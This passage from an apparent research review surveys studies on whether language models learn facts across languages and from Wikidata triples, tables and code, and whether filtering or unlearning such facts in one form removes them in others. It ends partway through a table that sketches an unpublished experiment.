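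Many apparent transfers turned out to be easy guesses. The prompt "Sega Sports R&D is owned by" contains its own answer, and a Korean name is a strong clue to a person's native language. After excluding such cases, the researchers still found some facts that were hard to guess, such as that *Crime & Punishment* originally aired on NBC. They concluded that real transfer occurs but is limited.

The low overlap between neurons is only indirect evidence of separate storage. Zhao and colleagues measured activity at the blank, where the model produces its answer, so some of the differences may come from converting the answer into different languages. They also caution that the findings may not apply to large models that generate text.

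Blum and colleagues trained tiny models on two artificial languages. Some models developed one representation of a fact for both languages, and others developed a separate one for each. The separation happened very early in training. A score for how similar a model's representations were in the two languages predicted how accurately it recalled facts across them.

Model editing, which changes selected weights so that a model gives a new answer (for example, that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome), offers another test. If all languages used one stored copy, an edit made in English should change the answer in every language. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, edited facts in English in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B and tested four other languages. With the AlphaEdit method on one set of facts, Llama ranked the new answer above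 the old one for 97% of facts in English and 90% in German, but only 59% in Hindi, 58% in Chinese and 54% in Urdu. A model that ranked the two answers at random would score about 50%, so the last three figures may reflect very little transfer. The measure is also erratic, since German scored higher than English with an older method, ROME.

Verma and colleagues also worked out why the edits fail to carry over. The methods treat an MLP as a lookup table, in which an input pattern, the key, retrieves an output pattern, the value. A ROME edit adds a change $r_1$ to the output for the English key $k_1$. For the same subject in another language, with key $k_2$, the edit adds only $\alpha r_1$, where

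$$\alpha = \frac{k_1^{\top} C^{-1} k_2}{k_1^{\top} C^{-1} k_1}$$

and $C$ describes how keys are distributed in ordinary text. If the two keys are identical, $\alpha$ is 1 and the whole edit carries over. In Llama, it peaked at about 0.4 for German and stayed below 0.08 for Hindi and Urdu at every layer. Even a larger $\alpha$ would not have been enough, because the change needed in the other language, $r_2$, pointed largely in a different direction from $r_1$. Further training that brought the keys closer together improved the transfer of edits only partly.

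Llama therefore has no single entry at these layers that an English edit can overwrite for every language. But Verma and colleagues point out that a method may write its edit at a different layer from the one where the model stored the original fact. Languages could still share a copy of the old fact elsewhere, while the edit adds a new answer that the model can retrieve only in English and similar languages.

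### Switching off parts of larger models

In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026), Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn tested storage more directly in two larger models, GLM-4.5-Air (106 billion weights) and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both are mixture-of-experts models. In most layers, they replace the single MLP with 128 small ones, called experts, and use eight of them for each token.

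The researchers asked difficult factual questions in 12 to 42 languages. For each question, they identified the experts that the model used more in languages where it answered correctly than in languages where it failed. They then switched off these experts, about 20 out of roughly 6,000, and asked again. GLM lost 48% of its previously correct answers and Qwen lost 36%. When they instead switched off the experts identified for a different question, each model lost only about 7%.

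These losses suggest that different languages depend on some of the same parts of the model to recall a fact. For 69 of the 381 questions, GLM could no longer answer correctly in any language. It had previously answered the 381 questions correctly in an average of about ten languages each, although the 69 may include many that it had answered in only a few.

For the other questions, the model could still answer in at least one language after the experts were switched off. Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that the models can use other pathways. Switching off experts was much less effective for facts that a model knew in more than 80% of the languages, perhaps because it had more ways to recall them. The method could not test facts that a model knew in every language, because it needs failures for comparison. It also favours shared parts, because it searches for experts common to several languages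 in which the model recalled the fact. An expert that a model needs for recall may help retrieve the fact without storing it.

The evidence on large models therefore doesn't settle how they store facts. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), Elhelo, Globerson and Geva review earlier work and write that the question of whether storage is shared or language-specific "remains largely unanswered". The largest commercial models are even harder to study because outsiders can't inspect their hidden states.

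### What each arrangement predicts for unlearning

Suppose a model learned Keto Varamidze's birthplace from both English and Russian documents, and a developer then makes it unlearn the fact in English. If the model stores one copy and unlearning erases it, the model should lose the fact in both languages. If it stores separate copies and unlearning erases only the English one, it should still be able to give the birthplace in Russian.

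With a shared store and separate steps for each language, the result depends on what unlearning changes. Erasing the store would remove the fact everywhere. Changing how the model reads the English question, or how it produces the English answer, would leave the store intact. Asking in one language for an answer in the other helps to tell these cases apart:

| What unlearning changes | English question, English answer | English question, Russian answer | Russian question, English answer | Russian question, Russian answer |
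|---|---|---|---|---|
| The single copy or shared store | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| The English copy, when there is also a Russian one | Lost | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| How the model reads the English question | Lost | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| How the model produces the English answer | Lost | Kept | Lost | Kept |

"Lost" means the model answers no better than a retain-only model. The row for separate copies assumes that the language of the question determines which copy the model uses, and that the model can express the fact in the other language. If the language of the answer determined the copy, the pattern would match the bottom row.

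All four changes make the model fail the usual test, an English question with an English answer. If the model fails on every route, the developer has some reason to think the fact is gone, although unlearning could have blocked every route to a fact that is still stored. If some routes still work, knowing which ones narrows down the explanation but can't prove that a second copy exists. Patching hidden states or switching off parts of the model could help show whether one does.

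*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that forgetting often spreads partly from one language to others, and treats this as evidence of shared storage. Partly erasing a shared store would cause partial loss, but a model with separate copies could show it too if the copies had some weights in common, or if unlearning had damaged the model's recall in general. Performance on the retain set can help rule out general damage. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) provides more targeted evidence. Removing a component shared by several languages caused forgetting in all of them, while removing what was specific to one language mainly affected that language. This fits a shared store with separate steps for each language.

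A model taught about an invented author only in English has no Russian documents from which to form a second copy of the facts. If unlearning them in English also removes them in Russian, that doesn't rule out separate copies of facts learned in both languages. To test for those copies, researchers would have to teach a fact in both languages and unlearn it in one.

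## Can a model state in prose a fact it saw only in a database or table?

A filter that removes every sentence about Keto Varamidze's birthplace, in every language, may still leave the Wikidata triple (Keto Varamidze, place of birth, Kutaisi). Experiments show that models can learn facts from triples and answer ordinary questions about them. In most of these experiments, the researchers first gave the model practice with other questions, and this practice matters a great deal. There is very little evidence on tables.

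### Triples compared with sentences

The best comparison of triples with prose is from 2022, and no one appears to have repeated it with current models. In *SKILL*, Moiseev, Dong and colleagues (2022) continued training T5, a family of Google models that learn by filling in blanks in text. They trained one copy of each model on 35.7 million Wikidata triples and another on 15.6 million sentences that a language model had written from the same version of Wikidata.

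In both cases, the researchers blanked out the subject or the object and trained the model to restore it. The triple version of one fact was "Pulp Fiction, award received," followed by a blank for "Palme d'Or". The sentence version said that Quentin Tarantino won the prize for the film in 1994, with the prize's name blanked out. Half of the training text was ordinary web pages, which helped the models keep their general language ability. As a control, the researchers trained a third copy on the same amount of web text without the Wikidata facts.

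Moiseev and colleagues then fine-tuned every copy on question-answer pairs and tested it on new questions without giving it any documents. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for the largest model, which has 11 billion weights.

| Additional training | FreebaseQA | WikiHop | TriviaQA subset | Natural Questions subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 24.8 | 53.1 | 43.7 |
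| Web text only | 44.1 | 22.2 | 52.2 | 40.3 |
| Triples and web text | 47.3 | 27.7 | 54.2 | 44.4 |
| Sentences and web text | 45.9 | 26.3 | 54.2 | 44.2 |

Most FreebaseQA and WikiHop questions have answers in Wikidata. For the other two tests, the researchers selected questions that were more likely to have answers there, and they found no significant improvement on the full sets. At each of the three model sizes, the copy trained on triples and the copy trained on sentences scored within 1.4 points of each other on the four tests in the table.

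That similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because neither kind of training added much. Triples raised the largest model's scores by less than three points over the original model. The gain over the control was as high as 5.4 points, but partly because the control's extra training on web text lowered its scores. T5 had probably already learned many of the facts from the web, and 35.7 million triples are a lot to memorize. The smaller models saw each triple about seven times, and the largest trained for only a fifth as many steps.

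Moiseev and colleagues got a much clearer result with a smaller database. They trained a T5 model with about 800 million weights on 134,741 triples about films, repeating the whole set roughly 380 times, and again fine-tuned it on questions before the test.

| Type of question | Example | No additional training | Web text only | Film triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | What films does Paresh Rawal appear in? | 24.5 | 23.5 | 71.5 |
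| Two steps | Who are the directors of the films written by Laura Kerr? | 32.7 | 32.8 | 33.6 |
| Three steps | Who directed the movies written by the writer of *Millennium Actress*? | 42.3 | 39.7 | 43.4 |

The model learned facts from the triples and could use them to answer questions in prose, but it could rarely combine them. To answer the question about Laura Kerr, it had to recall which films she wrote and then who directed them, and learning the individual triples barely helped. The original model's higher scores on the more complicated questions suggest that it had learned from the practice questions to guess likely answers.

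T5 had to answer immediately. A current model that writes out its reasoning might do better, because it could split the question about Laura Kerr into two simpler ones. The film experiment also had no copy trained on sentences for comparison. Its large effect therefore shows only that a model can learn facts from triples. The evidence that it learns them as well as it does from prose comes from the much smaller effects in the Wikidata experiment.

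### Memorizing 46 million triples

He, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, tested how much of a large database a model could hold. They removed web addresses, images, coordinates and subjects without a Wikipedia page from Wikidata, leaving 46 million triples about 10.5 million people, places and other things. They trained two T5 models and two sizes of LLaMA-2 to produce each triple's object from its labelled subject and relation. For example, given "Palaeontological Museum, Munich" and "architect", the model learned to produce "Leonhard Romeis". They trained the models more often on triples that were harder to learn.

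He and colleagues then tested the models on 10,000 of these triples in the same format. LLaMA-2 with 13 billion weights reached an F1 score of 81.6%, and the larger T5 model reached 63.1%. F1 gives partial credit when a model's answer shares some words with the correct one, so these figures are not the share of facts memorized. All the models were better at common facts than at rare ones.

He and colleagues used PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions made from Wikidata triples, to test whether the models could also answer in prose. One question is "Who is the author of *Binary*?", and the answer is Michael Crichton. They fine-tuned the models on 11,400 of the questions and tested them on the other 2,900. Models that had trained on the triples did clearly better than the original models given the same fine-tuning, and their scores generally rose as they memorized more triples. The researchers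 did not train a copy on equivalent sentences, so their experiment can't show whether prose would have worked better.

### What practice with questions adds

Both teams fine-tuned their models on questions before testing them in prose. The fine-tuning could have taught the models how to give a short answer, or that the database field "author" answers the question "Who wrote it?" Neither experiment shows how well the models could have answered without fine-tuning. If the models needed it to answer, a developer who tested a model before fine-tuning might wrongly conclude that filtering had removed a fact.

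Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) separated the two stages in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*. They invented 100 facts for each of five relations, including authors, capitals and mothers, and replaced each relation with a new, meaningless token. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, might learn that "Cody Ross" came after "Gene Finley" and this token, with no sign that Cody Ross was Gene Finley's mother. After 20 repetitions of every fact, the researchers asked about the facts in ordinary English, and Qwen produced the right name within 50 tokens 36% of the time.

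They then fine-tuned Qwen on half of the facts, using one meaningful wording for each relation. After one pass through these examples, 50 per relation, it scored 76% on the remaining facts, even though the test used ten different wordings. The fine-tuning examples did not contain the tested answers, so Qwen must have memorized them earlier and learned how to retrieve them during fine-tuning. Seven other models with 1 to 14 billion parameters also improved.

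The scoring makes the improvement look larger than it was. When the researchers followed a person's name with unrelated text, such as small talk about the weather, the fine-tuned model still produced the memorized answer 26% of the time. By a stricter measure, the probability that Qwen would give the answer immediately after a new wording rose from about 0 to 0.17, though this excludes any answer given later in the reply.

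After eight passes through a single practice example, a question and answer relating a book to its author, Qwen could answer about 75% of such questions in new wordings. How well it had memorized the facts mattered more than the amount of practice. With 50 practice examples, it answered 35% of these questions if it had seen each fact three times in the first stage, 89% after six times and 98% after ten.

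Wu and colleagues also asked Qwen the questions in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese after it had practised only in English. It could answer many of them when the names kept their English form, but failed when the researchers translated the names too. Gaber and colleagues similarly found that facts hardly passed between languages that shared few tokens during pretraining. A database entry in the Latin alphabet might therefore help a model answer a Russian question that contains "Keto Varamidze", but not one that contains "Кето Варамидзе".

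The meaningless token was still necessary. When Qwen memorized pairs of names with nothing between them, later practice barely helped it answer questions in new wordings. It apparently needed a shared marker, even a meaningless one, for all the facts with the same relation. Wikidata's code for place of birth, P19, could be that marker. But a model trained on a raw export would also have to learn which code stands for Varamidze. Moiseev et al. and He et al. used readable names, so their results don't cover raw exports.

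### Facts that are stored but out of reach

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed that a model can store a fact perfectly and still be unable to answer a question about it, even after practice with questions. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography used six sentences to give the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work, in that order. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

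The models could reproduce the biographies almost word for word, but they answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. They did best on birth dates, which always came straight after the name, but scored only 33% even on those. Larger models and longer training did not solve the problem. When the researchers wrote five biographies of each person, with different wordings and the sentences in a different order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

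To explain the difference, Allen-Zhu and Li tried to predict each fact from the model's internal activity at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, their accuracy for the employer stayed at 2% until the word just before it, then jumped to nearly 100%. The model had linked the employer to all the earlier sentences instead of to the person's name. A question contains only the name and the relation, which was not enough for the model to retrieve the answer. With five varied biographies per person, they could predict all six facts almost perfectly before the model had read any of them.

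Copies of a fact can therefore give a model more chances to memorize it, and variety among the copies helps the model connect the fact to the right name. A translation can provide some of this variety. Allen-Zhu and Li mention that adding French versions of the biographies raised accuracy to about 40%.

Training on biographies and questions together also worked. Even with one biography per person, the models correctly answered 86.6% of questions about people who did not appear in the practice questions. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) studied why in three pretrained models with about 3 to 4 billion weights. Models that learned the biographies first and the questions afterwards stored the facts as well as models with mixed training, but their accuracy on questions about people outside the practice questions was more than 38 percentage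 points lower.

To measure how many stored facts the questions failed to reach, they trained a simple classifier to read the answer from the model's internal activity on a question. They then applied the same classifier to its activity on the biography:

$$\text{failure ratio} = \frac{A_{\text{biography}} - A_{\text{question}}}{A_{\text{biography}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{biography}}$ and $A_{\text{question}}$ are the classifier's accuracies on the biography and the question. A ratio of 0 means the classifier recovers as many facts from questions as from biographies, and a ratio of 1 means it recovers none from questions. The ratio was high when the model learned in two stages and low after mixed training. With mixed training, the model processed the biography and the question in similar ways, relying mainly on the person's name and the relation.

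These results seem to conflict with the experiments on triples, in which models learned the facts first and practised questions later. The format may explain the difference, because in a triple the name and the relation come directly before the object, with no other sentences for the model to rely on. A question could therefore recover a fact left in a database entry more easily than the same fact left in a single prose biography. This is an inference, since none of these studies compared triples with biographies written in a fixed order.

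### Learning the form before the fact

In the experiments so far, the practice came after the facts or together with them. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) put the practice first in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*. They taught one copy of a small model invented capitals in five forms, including statements, questions and commands, and taught another copy the same capitals only in statements. Both copies then learned 1,000 new capitals from statements such as "The capital of X is Y."

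When the researchers repeated the beginning of the statement, both copies completed it correctly more than 99% of the time. The researchers then asked with a list entry, "- Capital of X:", a form neither copy had seen. The copy that had practiced only one form never answered correctly, while the copy that had practiced five forms was right 97.7% of the time. Practice with currencies instead of capitals raised the score to 90%, and even practice with wrong capitals raised it to 64%. The copies had evidently learned a way of responding that did not depend on particular facts.

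The copy that failed had stored the capitals too. When Jang and colleagues replaced its hidden state just before the answer with the hidden state from a statement, its accuracy on the list form rose from 0 to 96%. However, even the copy with practice in five forms answered correctly only 17% of the time when the request was "X's capital is".

Their experiment tested whether a model could list facts it had learned from sentences, whereas the danger after filtering is that a model could state in a sentence a fact it had learned from a database. The result still suggests that a large model may need little extra practice to do this, because its pretraining data already contains questions, lists and statements about millions of other facts. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had much more varied pretraining than the main model in the experiment, answered 60% of the list requests without any help from the researchers.

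Much larger models also store facts that they can't always recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the article text that came before it. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95% to 98% of the facts. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, these models failed to recall 25% to 33% of the facts when asked directly. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled.

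The researchers counted a fact as recalled only if the model correctly answered four differently worded questions about it, so a model could often answer at least one question about a fact that was not counted as recalled. The facts came from articles rather than databases, but the results mean that a wrong answer from a leading model is poor evidence that filtering removed a fact, especially if the model had no chance to reason.

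### From the object back to the subject

A triple can also be easier to use in one direction than the other. A model that has learned (Keto Varamidze, place of birth, Kutaisi) might answer "Where was Keto Varamidze born?" but fail on "Which novelist was born in Kutaisi?" Researchers call this failure the reversal curse.

He and colleagues tested it with seven pairs of opposite relations. If a triple lists one person as another's mother, for example, the reverse triple lists the second person as the first one's child. They selected 1,050 triples whose reverse versions were not in the training data and asked the models for the missing subjects, still in the database format. The models got better at recalling the original triples as training continued but hardly improved on the reverse ones.

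The way a model trains on triples partly determines which directions it learns. He and colleagues always asked for the object, while Moiseev and colleagues sometimes blanked out the subject instead, which gave T5 practice in both directions. A model that trains by predicting the next token sees each triple only in the order the database lists it. A database can also contain the reverse fact as a separate entry, in which case the model doesn't have to infer it from the original.

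Practice can weaken the reversal curse, though it helps less than it does with connecting triples to prose. Wu and colleagues had Qwen memorize facts in one direction and then trained it on the reverse of some of them. For facts about mothers and children, its accuracy on the reversed facts it had not been trained on rose from 0 to 26%, while an ordinary fine-tuned model scored 1%.

Calderon and colleagues found that the problem persists in current models but concerns recall more than storage. A model may know that Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club but be unable to name the band that played its first concert there. When the researchers offered four possible answers, the models did no worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. Reasoning helped especially with reverse questions. A fact that seems missing when a developer asks in one direction may therefore still come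 out when a user asks in the other direction or suggests likely answers.

### Tables and infoboxes

No one appears to have published an experiment in which a model learned facts only from tables or infoboxes (the summary boxes beside Wikipedia articles) and was then asked about those facts in prose without being shown the table. None of the studies described above used CSV files, which store tables as plain text.

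The closest evidence comes from *Uncovering Limitations of Large Language Models in Information Seeking from Tables* (2024), which introduces a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about tables. Because the tables came from Wikipedia, the models could have memorized them during training. To check, the researchers asked the questions again without the tables, and all the models scored close to random guessing. This suggests the models had kept little usable knowledge of the tables. But the test did not show that the models had trained on those tables, and the models are now at least two years old.

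Other researchers have studied the opposite task, producing a table from memory. *Generating Tables from the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models* (2024) tested GPT-4 on reconstructing 100 Wikipedia tables, and its F1 score was only 19.6%. *RelationalFactQA* (2025) is a newer benchmark for similar tasks. Neither can show whether a model learns from tables, because the model could have learned the same facts from prose. A low score may also reflect the difficulty of writing out hundreds of entries without a mistake.

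Experiments on the best format for teaching facts mostly compare different kinds of prose. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, ran about 4,000 fine-tuning experiments on Google's Gemini 1.5 models. Question-answer pairs were among the most effective formats and Wikipedia-style articles among the least. After fine-tuning on 259 real articles about events in 2024, one of the models answered only 11% of questions about them. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports much smaller differences between formats. A model with 7 billion weights reached almost the same accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions whether it learned from textbooks, blogs or pages of questions and answers. Prose is therefore not always a good way to teach a model facts, and a table would not have to be very effective to match an article.

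The experiments on triples and biographies suggest that tables may be harder. In a table row, the model has to use the column heading or the position to recognize Kutaisi as a birthplace, whereas a Python dictionary repeats the label next to every value. The columns also come in a fixed order, like the facts in the biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li used, so a model might link Kutaisi to the whole row instead of to Varamidze's name. Many tables consist mainly of numbers, which Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab found harder to teach than other facts. A long table repeats the same pattern in every row, which could help a model learn what each column means, but only an experiment can show whether this outweighs the difficulties.

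### A database dump left in the training data

A developer might filter out every sentence that gives Varamidze's birthplace but miss a database dump that records it with readable names. The model may memorize that triple during pretraining. Instruction training then turns the model from a text predictor into an assistant, using examples of questions, requests and good replies. Even if none of these examples mentions Varamidze, they could teach the model to answer "Where was Keto Varamidze born?" from the triple, as the practice questions did for the invented facts of Wu and colleagues.

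This conclusion is an inference from several experiments. No published study appears to have removed the prose about a set of facts from a large training collection, left the database entries in place, trained a model from scratch, and asked it about those facts after instruction training. The experiments on triples all added the facts to pretrained models.

The greatest uncertainty is how often a model would see the triple. Moiseev and colleagues repeated their film database about 380 times, and Qwen answered only about a third of the questions in new wordings after seeing each fact three times. A single database dump in a large web collection might not be enough, particularly for an obscure novelist. But many websites copy data from Wikidata, so one entry could appear in the training data repeatedly. Larger models also need fewer repetitions, as He and colleagues found.

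Removing the triple itself may not be enough either. He and colleagues tested models on 1,200 facts missing from their database, each of which followed from two facts that were in it. Training on the database made the models better at supplying the missing facts, although the improvement eventually stopped. If a developer deleted the entry for Varamidze's country of birth, for example, the model might still infer it from one entry that gives her birthplace as Kutaisi and another that places Kutaisi in Georgia.

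## Can a model state in prose a fact it saw only in code?

Nobody appears to have taught a model facts about people or places only through code and then asked for them in prose. Related experiments suggest that a model could recall such facts in prose. Models memorize data that programmers write into code, and they can sometimes infer a rule that isn't written anywhere in the code.

Programmers can write Keto Varamidze's birthplace directly into code in several ways:

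```python
# Varamidze was born in Kutaisi, so list her under Georgia.
AUTHORS = {"Keto Varamidze": {"born": 1961, "birthplace": "Kutaisi"}}

def test_birthplace():
    assert lookup("Keto Varamidze").birthplace == "Kutaisi"
```

```sql
INSERT INTO authors (name, born, birthplace)
VALUES ('Keto Varamidze', 1961, 'Kutaisi');
```

The first line is a comment, which is ordinary prose. The dictionary below it and the test, which checks that the program returns the right city, both name the relation close to the object, much as a triple does. The SQL command, which adds a row to a database, is more like a table because a model has to match labels to values by position.

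Code can also imply the birthplace without naming it:

```python
home = birthplace("Keto Varamidze")
assert 170 < distance_km(home, "Tbilisi") < 200
assert 100 < distance_km(home, "Batumi") < 120
```

Kutaisi is the only large city that passes both checks. To learn the birthplace from these checks, a model would have to combine the two distances with geography it has already learned.

### Data that programmers write into code

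Developers collect training code mainly from GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, and they discard much of the data that comes with it. For the code-writing models described in *StarCoder* (2023), developers kept a file in JSON, a data format similar to a Python dictionary, only if it had 50 to 5,000 characters and more than half were letters. This removed 98% of the JSON by volume but only about 70% of the files, so a short file about one novelist could stay in. The code in *Common Corpus* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, includes no JSON or CSV files. But neither rule removes a dictionary inside a Python program.

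SQL commands like the one above may be less common. *SchemaDB* (2021) reports that SQL files on GitHub insert data less often than they do other jobs, such as updating a database's structure, but it covers only projects with a file that defines such a structure. Privacy measures can also remove part of a fact. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on StarCoder's data, from which StarCoder's developers had removed names, passwords and email addresses. If their software recognized "Keto Varamidze" as a name, the dictionary would still contain Kutaisi but would no longer link it to anyone.

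Some personal data survives removal and ends up in the weights. In *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation*, Ge, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that five commercial models reproduced personal data that also appears in public code. *Does Your Neural Code Completion Model Use My Code?* (2024) gives an example in which StarCoder, asked in plain English for a program, wrote one containing a username, email address, birthday and password. Such leaks seem uncommon in normal use. *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025) reports that unintentional disclosure was rare for every type of sensitive information it examined.

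A birthday is as much a fact as a birthplace, so these cases show that models can memorize facts from code. However, the models reproduced the data as code, and the studies did not test whether a model could answer an ordinary question about when the person was born.

Tests of factual recall in code models mostly concern facts about software. *SE Factual Knowledge in Frozen Giant Code Model* (2022) tests whether a model can recall the full names of programming functions. *CodeSimpleQA* (2025) contains prose questions about programming, but they come from documentation, so a model could have learned the answers from prose too.

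### Turning sentences into JSON

Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment on facts about the world in *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*. They collected 126 facts about events such as the 2024 Olympics and the fall of the Assad government in Syria, most of which the models had not seen. They then fine-tuned separate copies of each model on different tasks involving the same facts. One copy learned to turn a sentence into JSON, another to translate a French version of the sentence into English, and another to answer a question. All the copies then answered questions in English prose that were worded differently from the training questions.

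| Model | No fine-tuning | Sentence to JSON | French to English | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% | 29% | 12% | 61% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 5% | 25% | 20% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8% | 23% | 14% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16% | 17% | 22% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 15% | 39% | 34% | 72% |

Training on JSON noticeably helped four of these models but barely helped Gemma. However, each example also stated the fact in an English sentence before the JSON, and the JSON repeated that sentence alongside the names, dates and places in it.

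Jan and colleagues attribute the low scores to the type of task, since a model can convert a sentence without understanding it. The translation results support this, because four of the five copies trained on translation did worse than the copies trained to write JSON, even though they learned to write ordinary English sentences. In both tasks the prompt already contains the fact, so the model can produce the right output without memorizing it. During pretraining on a dictionary, by contrast, a model must predict "Kutaisi" from the code before it. The low JSON scores are therefore weak evidence that code is a poor way to learn facts.

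### Working out what a function does

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can infer a rule that no training document states. They gave meaningless names to 19 simple functions, such as adding 14 to a number or dividing it by three and rounding down, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict the output of short Python programs like this one:

```python
from functions import rkadzu
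print(rkadzu(19))
```

If `rkadzu` divides by three and rounds down, the correct output is 6. The training data contained 96,000 programs, none of which showed how any function worked. About half applied a single function to a number between -99 and 98. The others combined functions or added a number to a function's output, but used only eight of the 19 functions.

The researchers then asked the model what each function computed. They measured the probability it gave to a correct definition and compared this with how often it gave the same definition for other functions. Picking one of the 19 definitions at random would be right about 5% of the time.

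GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions in Python. It correctly defined the function that subtracts 1 about 65% of the time, but never the one that adds 5. It often answered that the add-5 function added 1, 2 or 3, so it had apparently learned that the function added a small number but not which one. It also struggled with functions that multiplied and then added, such as $3x+2$. In a separate experiment, the model could define a function that added 883, so unfamiliar numbers were not the main problem.

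The model's answers in plain language are more limited evidence, because it chose the correct description, such as "Adds 14 to the input", from a list of five. This shows that it could connect the outputs of code with an English description, but not that it could write one. When the researchers had the model write an answer, they asked for Python.

Two further results suggest that the model learned more than a list of inputs and outputs. First, it could give a possible input for an output, although its training examples always showed the input first. The reversal curse may not apply here because the model could already reverse simple arithmetic. Second, the fine-tuned model did better than the same model without fine-tuning when the latter had up to 200 of the examples in its prompt. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the model probably inferred the functions during training rather than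 recalling examples when questioned.

In another task, the programs printed whether the sum of several variables was odd or even, without giving the value of any single variable. GPT-3.5 later assigned an average probability of 80% to the correct value of each variable, compared with 50% for guessing between 0 and 1. A variable's value is more like a fact about Varamidze than a function is, because each variable has a name and one fixed value.

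The task closest to the distance checks above used sentences instead of code. The researchers gave the model distances and directions between places with names like "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 km away. GPT-3.5 named the hidden city correctly 56% of the time. The five hidden cities were all famous, including Paris and Tokyo, and the model saw about 5,000 examples for each. Public code won't contain thousands of clues to most novelists' birthplaces.

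Treutlein and colleagues describe the ability as unreliable and sensitive to how the question is worded. They considered the models of the time unlikely to infer hazardous knowledge this way, because that would require much more complicated inferences. GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, though the functions task was not one of them. Both models are now several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence of what the best current models could infer.

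### From source code to word problems

Code can also state a rule outright, which a model may then need to apply to a question in prose. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) first trained models on 100 invented arithmetic functions, using both the source code and word problems that gave examples of the functions' results. They then trained the models on only the source code of 100 new functions. Qwen3-14B solved 37% of word problems about the new functions.

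Models trained on either stage alone had little or no success. They needed practice connecting code with word problems, much as they needed practice connecting triples with questions. This practice also worked when it came after the models had seen all the source code, especially when the researchers rewarded correct answers instead of training the models to imitate worked ones.

Cook and colleagues also tested teaching in prose, which most of this research does not. They had GPT-4o describe the same functions in English and trained models on the descriptions. The models learned better from code, although the difference was smaller for larger models. Code may have an advantage here because it states a calculation more precisely than English does. It would probably not have that advantage for a birthplace, which a short sentence can state as precisely as a dictionary in code.

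### A possible link between code and English

If a model converts code and prose into a similar internal form, a question in English could activate what it learned from a program. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose that models do this for many kinds of input, including languages, arithmetic, code, images and sound. They call the shared form a semantic hub and expect it to be biased towards the language that dominates the training data, usually English.

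For two matching inputs, such as a program and its description, the hypothesis predicts:

$$\text{sim}(h_{\text{code}}, h_{\text{matching English}}) > \text{sim}(h_{\text{code}}, h_{\text{unrelated English}})$$

Here $h$ is the model's hidden state in a middle layer, and $\text{sim}$ measures how similar two hidden states are. The comparison with unrelated English matters because any two hidden states may be somewhat similar.

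Translations between English and Chinese produced similar hidden states, but Wu, Yu and colleagues found that functions and their written specifications corresponded too loosely to do the same. Because this comparison was not a clear test for code, they instead used the logit lens to look for English words in Llama-2's middle layers while it processed short Python programs.

At the 6,923 commas inside lists, the middle layers gave "and" a higher probability than "or", "not" or the token that actually came next, as if the model were continuing an English list. In a second test, on 540 values that programs passed to functions, the hidden state before each value was at first closer to the name of the value's role, such as "end", and became closer to the value itself only in the last layers.

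To test whether the model used this information, the researchers changed its hidden states as it wrote code. In Python, `range(5)` and `range(0, 5)` produce the same numbers, but only the second includes the starting point explicitly. The researchers took 159 places where a program used the short form and added the difference between the vectors for the words "start" and "end" at layer 17. Llama-2 switched to the long form in up to 67% of cases, depending on the strength of the added vector.

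The intervention shows that the words' vectors can affect how the model writes code. It is less clear that the effect comes from a representation shared with English prose, because "start" and "end" are also common words in programs. The experiment also concerned the structure of code, not facts about the world.

Wu, Yu and colleagues came closer to testing facts by pairing sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with logical formulas that marked Eleanor as the seller and Evelyn as the recipient. A sentence's hidden state was more similar to that of its own formula than to that of the same formula with the names swapped. Shared words can't explain this, because both formulas contained the same ones. The effect was weak in BLOOM, the oldest type of model they tested. They did not follow up with an intervention.

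This suggests that a model may process a sentence and a structured record of the same event in similar ways when both are in its input. To recall a fact, the model must also store it when it reads the code and retrieve it later in response to a question. Similar processing did not guarantee shared recall across languages, since Verma and colleagues' English edits often failed to change answers in Hindi or Chinese.

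### The experiment nobody has published

A direct test would use invented facts. Researchers would train three copies of the same model and ask all of them the same questions in prose:

| Copy | Where the invented facts appear | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Only in dictionaries, SQL commands and tests | Measures recall from code |
| Prose | Only in English sentences | Shows how well the model could learn the same facts from prose |
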